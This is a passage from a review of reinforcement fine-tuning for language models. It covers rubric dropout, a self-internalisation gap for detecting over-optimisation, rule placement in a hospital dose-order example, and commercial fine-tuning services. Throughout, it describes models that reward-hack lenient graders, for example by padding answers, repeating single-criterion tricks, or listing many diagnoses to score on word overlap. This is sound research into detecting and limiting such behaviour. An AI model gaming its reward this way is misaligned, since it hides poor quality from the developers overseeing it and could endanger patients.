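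They then used the rubrics to train three small models and got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the experiments didn't track an independent score during training. The attacker, quality judge and reviewer also ran on the same language model, so the rubrics would probably still miss any defect that this model doesn't detect.

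### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Rubric dropout keeps the rubric and the grader unchanged but varies which criteria count towards the reward. With a fixed rubric, a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to appear well organised, earns reward at every update. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore remove a random share f of each prompt's criteria at every update, always keeping at least three. All outputs in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable. The grader still marks the whole rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra grading.

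Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies every output's average advantage by 1 − f, which doesn't change how the outputs compare. It does add noise. If each criterion drops out independently, the variance of an output's advantage is

f(1 − f) · Σₖ wₖ² · δₖ²

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is the output's mark on it minus the group's average mark. Suppose two orders are both 2 points above their group's average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria that contribute 0.5 each. With f = 0.5, both have an average advantage of 1, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first order and 0.5 for the second. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow the learning of single-criterion tricks more than that of broad improvements. The team presents this as a motivation for the method and not as a proven explanation.

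The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 updates, GPT-4o-mini and a held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. The held-out judge cost about 20 times as much per token. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. All figures except the peak are averages over updates 400 to 600.

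| Measure | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out judge's score, peak | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Held-out judge's score, late in training | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Gap between the two judges, in points | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Reward on training questions | 98.0% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 95.7% |

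A constant gap between the two judges' scores could mean only that one judge is stricter, so a gap that widens during training is better evidence of over-optimisation. Without dropout, the medical gap grew from 29 to 44 points as the held-out judge's score fell and GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. Dropout reduced the gap late in training by 1.9 points in medicine and 7.7 in science, with little effect on the training reward.

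Most of the decline remained with dropout. On science questions, the held-out judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Yang and colleagues report that every science answer the model trained without dropout gave late in training reached the length limit, so cut-off answers may explain some of the difference. A developer with a held-out judge would have done better to keep the best checkpoint, which even without dropout scored 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout.

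The smaller gains could be due to chance. The team repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with 50% dropout. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The 3.1-point difference between identical runs is larger than the 1.9-point medical gain in the table, although the science gain is more than twice as large. Removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical score than no dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good.

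Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria reward the same behaviour and each independently drops out half the time, all three are absent in only 12.5% of updates. The team therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the late score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and three model sizes. The 2.8-point gain came from one pair of runs in the setting with two runs of each method. The other pair showed a loss of 1.1 points.

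Dropout gives training no new information about quality, so the argument about indistinguishable records applies to it too. It helps if tricks depend on fewer criteria than good answers do, but it cannot reward a requirement that the rubric omits or correct a grader that is lenient on every criterion. At update 600 with dropout, GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 37.9% of the medical criteria, according to the held-out judge, compared with 41.5% without it. Dropout is also risky for rules that must always count. A maximum-dose rule would have no effect on about half the updates, so a hospital should exempt it from dropout, a variation that Yang and colleagues suggest but did not test.

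### Comparing the policy with and without the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also introduces a warning signal that needs no second judge, the self-internalisation gap. At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated the log-probability that the same policy gives each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

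Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt and rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is negative on average because these answers are typical of what the policy writes when it sees the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

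Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the score from the panel of stronger graders at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of training will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is a harder test. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing midway through training, and its best value came within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. Growing answer length doesn't explain the signal, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stalled.

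The gap was also a good stopping rule for larger policies. Across medical runs with three model sizes, stopping when the gap was at its best value lost at most 0.13% of the panel's peak score, while stopping at the highest training score lost 0.45% to 1.81%. These differences are small because the panel's score mostly levelled off in those runs and did not collapse.

The impossibility result still applies here, because the gap depends only on the policy and the text of the prompts and rubrics. Whatever the gap shows, some definition of quality fits all the grader's scores and implies the opposite. The signal works because the model has already learned a lot about how to meet the criteria in pretraining. Before any reinforcement learning, the model given the rubric earned 0.75 from the panel on medical questions and 0.65 on science questions. In the runs with the weak grader, these scores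 never fell below their starting values, and they stayed at least 0.45 and 0.32 higher, respectively, than those of the policy without the rubric. The policy given the rubric therefore served as a steady example of good answers, and the gap measured how closely the ordinary policy resembled it. The high correlation shows that what the model had learned in pretraining was reliable in these experiments, but nothing guarantees that it will be on another task.

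The gap also can't show what the rubric leaves out, because the comparison answers are guided by the same rubric. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, but judges who did not see the rubric mostly preferred the original model's answers.

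## When rewards beat prompts, labelled examples and decoding limits

A developer can avoid over-optimising a reward by putting the rule outside the reward. The hospital could state the maximum dose in the prompt, train on example orders that respect it, block excessive doses while the model writes, or discard orders that exceed it. These options usually cost less than reinforcement fine-tuning, and the last two can guarantee that no accepted order exceeds the maximum, which a reward cannot do.

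| Where the rule goes | What it guarantees | Main costs | Rules it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing, though changes take effect at once | Extra text in every request | Rules that change often and that the model can already follow |
| Labelled examples | Nothing | Writing and checking the examples | Conventions that are easier to show than to state |
| Decoder | Every finished output has a permitted form | Software that tracks which tokens are allowed, and distorted choices | File formats and lists of allowed values |
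| Filter | No output that fails the checker gets through | Redrawing rejected outputs, or passing them to a person | Hard limits that a program can check during use |
| Reward | Nothing, though violations become rarer | Many samples, a reliable verifier and monitoring for reward hacking | Rules that take reasoning to follow and are easier to check than to demonstrate |

A decoder limit sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest, which can push the model into an output that is permitted but wrong. Suppose a hospital's model writes drug orders one digit at a time, and the maximum dose is 500 mg. Without the limit, the model would write 500 mg in 10% of orders and start the dose with a 1 in the other 90%. Of the doses starting with 1, 99% would be 1,000 mg and 1% would be 100 mg. The decoder allows the 1 because 100 mg is a legal dose, and it blocks only the last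 zero of 1,000. As a result, 90% of the finished orders are for 100 mg, a tenth of the model's most likely dose. If the hospital instead discarded each order above the maximum and generated a new one, only about 8% of the finished orders would be for 100 mg.

A filter that redraws until an order passes requires no training, and it produces the same distribution that the exponential formula gives for a pass-or-fail reward as β approaches zero. Lowering β reduces the share of failing outputs, while the passing ones keep their original proportions relative to one another. The filter can be safer than training when the checker is lenient. The policy in the earlier example started with 10% correct orders and 30% incorrect orders that the checker accepted. With a filter, it would deliver correct orders 25% of the time, whereas training eventually drove its accuracy below 3%. If those starting shares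 were reversed, training would do better than the filter's 75%.

If a share p of outputs pass, a filter needs 1/p draws on average. Suppose each draw costs one cent, and $1,000 of training raises the pass rate from 80% to 99%. That saves 0.24 draws per order, so the training pays for itself after about 417,000 orders. If the training raises the rate from 10% to 90%, it pays for itself after about 11,000 orders. Training also has a clear advantage when the checker needs a reference answer, because the hospital has reference answers for old charts but not for the next patient.

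For the medication orders, the four places divide the work roughly like this:

| Rule | Prompt | Labelled examples | Decoder or filter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid schema | Often enough, but not always | Teach it quickly | Decoder guarantees it | Rarely needed |
| Maximum dose | Can state this patient's limit | Must cover many drugs and patients | Filter stops every overdose that the dose table covers | Reduces the number of rejected orders |
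| Supporting guideline | Can supply the guidelines | Show good citations | Can confirm that the guideline exists | A grader can reward real support |
| Brevity | Can ask for a short note | Show which warnings to keep | Can cap the length, even mid-warning | May teach the model to drop warnings |

The methods can also be combined. In the worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to the company's training service, the decoder enforces the JSON schema and the reward covers only the content of the fields. Decoding limits can't supply that content, and in the process-diagram study a grammar made more outputs valid without correcting their other faults. Prompting is the easiest option to test, but it barely changed accuracy in the aerial-image experiments, where the difficulty was recognising the scene.

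### Enough successes to learn from

GRPO learns from a pass-or-fail rule only when a group contains both passes and failures. If each of G samples passes independently with probability p, they all pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The share of useful groups is what remains:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance that a sample passes | Useful groups, 8 samples | Useful groups, 64 samples |
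|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47.4% |

The formula is symmetrical, so training slows down again as violations become rare. If a model already respects the dose limit 99% of the time, only about one in 13 groups of eight responses gives a useful contrast between compliant and violating responses. A filter handles the remaining violations better.

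An average pass rate can be misleading. If the model always passes on half the charts and always fails on the other half, the average is 50% but no group is useful. The developer should sample several orders for each of a few hundred charts and count the groups that contain both passes and failures.

### Cheap to check and hard to satisfy emptily

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs many more checks than SFT needs examples. With eight samples per chart and ten passes through the data, the verifier scores 80 orders per chart. Suppose a pharmacist takes five minutes to write a good order and one minute to check one. Checking all 80 by hand would then take 80 minutes, 16 times as long as writing one example. A reward saves expert time only if a program or a grader does nearly all the checking.

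Checkers that compare answers with a reference also need labels, so a developer who has labels could try SFT first. The reward still has one advantage, because its labels need only contain the final answer, whereas SFT may also need an expert or a stronger model to write out the reasoning.

The rule must also be hard to satisfy without doing the task. An order for 0 mg is below every maximum dose, and a chatbot that refuses everything never gives harmful advice, which is why OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards also gave needless refusals low scores. A model can also earn reward by guessing. If a field has three possible values, a model that always writes the same one could be right a third of the time, and GRPO reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a reasoned answer. Before training, a developer can score a few outputs that make no attempt at the task, such as a blank note, a zero dose or the same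 order for every patient. If any of them scores well, the reward needs another rule.

### Does SFT only memorise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for rewards over labelled examples in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. One task was to combine four playing cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to navigate city streets, using compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated which rule applied.

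Further tests kept the rules but changed the images, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities.

| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation as text, new rule | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images, new rule | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
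| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The navigation figures for new rules are the share of correct steps, and the card figures are the share of problems solved. SFT did worst where the rule changed most visibly, probably because the model kept using compass directions whatever the prompt required. A hospital could run the same test by changing a dose limit in the prompt and checking whether the model follows the new limit.

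During reinforcement learning, the model could answer several times and see the verifier's response after each attempt, which many applications don't allow. Reinforcement learning raised performance on the new card rule by 5.99 points with up to ten attempts, but by only 0.48 with a single attempt. With a single attempt, the large gap between reinforcement learning and SFT would therefore come mostly from the harm that SFT did. Reinforcement learning also failed without initial SFT, because the base model rambled and the verifier couldn't find its answers, and it failed when the starting model had already had too much SFT on one rule.

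Every SFT example used the same rule, so the model didn't need to read it. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, varied the prompts during SFT, and the model then coped with unfamiliar instructions without getting worse at the original task. Examples with written-out reasoning helped it with harder problems, such as using five cards instead of four. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap to the data and tries to close it by filtering the SFT examples. So Chu and colleagues' results show a danger of narrow examples more than a limit of SFT. But varied examples cost money, and a reward can be a cheaper way to get the same effect.

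In specialist fields, reinforcement fine-tuning has beaten SFT when both trained on the same material, but by very different margins. Cao and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning led by 0.3 points on medical images with eight examples per category. Bhattarai and colleagues found a 30-point lead on technical documents, where the grader used in training also marked the test.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

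A reward can also make a model better at what it could already do without teaching it anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right.

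The trained models solved more problems than the original models when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them on every benchmark. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts before training than after it.

For example, suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves A at least once and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model never solves B.

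Lucky guesses explain little of the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a school mathematics set. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where a guess rarely passes every unit test. The trained models' solutions were also already reasonably probable under the original models. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results, whereas SFT on a stronger model's solutions added new ways of reasoning.

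These findings come from training runs in early 2025 on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training or interaction over several turns might achieve more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where and What to Reward?* that trained models stayed ahead for every k up to 32 on 90 competition problems. This is consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose curves often crossed at larger k.

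For a hospital that needs one order per patient, a rise from 11% to 45% on the first attempt is valuable whether or not the ability is new. The distinction matters more when the model never produces a good order for some kind of patient, because examples from an expert or a stronger model are then a better starting point than a reward.

### Why a random reward is a useful control

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, even a poor reward might be enough to bring them out. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports the result that Gupta and Joshi review: random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of the gain that correct ones did. Correct rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 points. If the random run is the baseline, the information in the correct answers accounts for only 7.7 of those points.

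In theory a random reward should teach nothing. The advantage is unrelated to the output and averages zero, so the updates cancel out over many samples. Researchers have proposed three reasons why they didn't:

- **Clipping.** GRPO's limit on each update breaks the balance and amplifies what the model already tends to do. Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code happens to work well on these problems.
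- **Memory.** Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes the gains to the model retrieving stored answers.
- **Model strength.** Other researchers calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and report gains from random rewards in strong models outside the Qwen family.

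The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model, which fits the memory explanation. The studies also used different prompts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen mathematics models are very sensitive to whether the prompt asks for a boxed answer, so the score can shift before training starts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the wording of the prompt can affect training even when neither the question nor the reward contains useful information.

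A developer can guard against all this by repeating the training with rewards assigned by coin toss. The gain over that run measures the rule's contribution better than the gain over the model before fine-tuning. A run that rewards only format is a useful second control, because a base model often improves just by putting its answer where the checker reads it. The test questions should be newer than the model or come from private data, such as hospital charts.

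### What carries over to rules nobody rewarded

Yin and colleagues asked whether training on checkable tasks also improves open-ended ones, and vice versa. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the prompts and the reward between runs. The reward came from either a program that checked the final answer or a learned reward model that scored the whole response without a reference answer.

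| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| SFT on mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 14.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| SFT on conversations | 46.2 | 2.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
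| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics with the checker produced much worse chat than training on chat. More checkable data is unlikely to close that gap, since another model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower chat scores but the same ranking.

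All eight reward configurations in the main comparison gained six to nine points on MATH-500, but this transfer to mathematics could come partly from bringing out what the model already knew, because it was a Qwen model and none of the configurations used a random reward. An analysis of the errors rules out better formatting as the main cause, since reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while correct solutions in the wrong format made up only 1.8% to begin with. SFT is a weak baseline here because it used different data from the reward runs, although SFT on mathematics matched the checker on AIME.

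For the hospital, the more useful result is that training on checkable rules transferred poorly to open-ended quality. A reward for valid schemas and safe doses may do little for the clarity of the notes, which would need a grader or good examples. The order of training also matters. Yin and colleagues got their best MATH-500 score, 83.2, by training with the checker first and the reward model second. The same run scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2, well below the 61.2 from training on chat alone.

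### OpenAI's service

OpenAI sold reinforcement fine-tuning as a service for its o4-mini reasoning model. Customers uploaded prompts and defined a grader, which could compare text with a reference, run the customer's Python code, get a score from another model, or combine several of these in a formula. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of the reward comes from an exact match on a field that can be "yes", "no" or "needs review", and half comes from another model's score for the explanation.

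OpenAI gives five conditions for using the method:

- Experts working independently agree on the right answer.
- One of the available graders can score the task.
- The model's scores vary, and are not all at the minimum or the maximum.
- The model already succeeds some of the time.
- A lucky guess can't earn a high reward.

The third and fourth follow from the formula for mixed groups. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* adds that scores should rise smoothly as answers improve, and that customers should balance their data if one label is much more common.

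A smooth score can be easy to exploit. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a grader for 100 medical questions that weights word overlap at 85% and an exact match at 15%. Before fine-tuning, o4-mini averaged between 0.57 and 0.59. The correct answer "gallstone ileus" scored 0.82 because the reference spelled it "gall stone". "Hypopituitarism" scored 0.48 when the answer was "pituitary adenoma", a different diagnosis that shares some letters. The word-overlap measure also ignores extra words, so a response that listed dozens of diseases would score 0.85 if the right one was among them.

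VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* lists large gains reported by OpenAI's early customers: Accordance AI improved accuracy in tax analysis by 39%, Ambience Healthcare beat physicians by 12 points at assigning medical billing codes, and Harvey improved its F1 score for extracting legal citations by 20%. OpenAI chose to publish these customers' results, and none of them includes a comparison with SFT on the same data.

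An outside test had more mixed results. Jesson compared the service with SFT on three tasks in *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, written for TensorZero, which makes tools for language-model applications.

- **Extracting names from text.** Reinforcement fine-tuning on ten examples improved o4-mini and cost $65.07. SFT on the full training set of 127 examples gave better results for $0.41.
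- **Working in a computer terminal.** Reinforcement fine-tuning on two conversations cost $168.57 and improved performance significantly. SFT made it worse, even with all the data.
- **Customer service.** SFT did better, and reinforcement fine-tuning made the model worse than before.

Model grading made up 22% to 23% of the cost of the first two reinforcement runs. SFT used a different base model, GPT-4.1 mini, and the training sets were tiny, so the test is better evidence about prices than about the methods. The pattern is still plausible, because name extraction depends largely on conventions that examples can show, while terminal tasks can be solved in many ways and a program can test the result.

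### What developers can use now

OpenAI is closing the service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning, and in July it excluded those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can create training jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* had listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. The November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes them, probably because the date has passed. Tessl, a software company, links the closure to frontier models that reduce the need for fine-tuning.

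A fine-tuned model lasts only as long as its provider keeps the base model running. The hospital could move its prompts, examples, dose checker and filter to another model within days, but it would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model.

Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a similar service for o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. The service pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000. Python graders have no network access and must finish within two minutes. A dose checker therefore could not query the hospital's database, but each prompt can include the patient's maximum dose as a hidden field. In April, Microsoft (2026) added three GPT-4.1 models as graders. According to its documentation, a large gap between the rewards on training and validation prompts is a sign of reward hacking. This check can miss a trick that also works on the validation prompts, because the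 same grader scores both sets.

Other providers train open-weight models, which customers can keep. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers SFT and reinforcement learning for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Anthony (2026) reports in *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* that Google's OpenRL runs the training loop on Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters of computers.

Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, provides the hardware and lets customers write the training loop. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), Tinker supports models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and customers supply their own loss and rewards. This freedom matters for some domain rules because a service that accepts only one score per output can't normalise each rule separately, adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training or compare the output distributions for two versions of a chart.

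Tinker also offers a method between SFT and reward-based training, in which the model learns from its own responses, guided by expert examples. In the company's chart, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's tool-use accuracy from 42.9% to 70.6%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary SFT. Some of the benefit developers seek from a reward may therefore come from training on the model's own outputs, which doesn't require a verifier.
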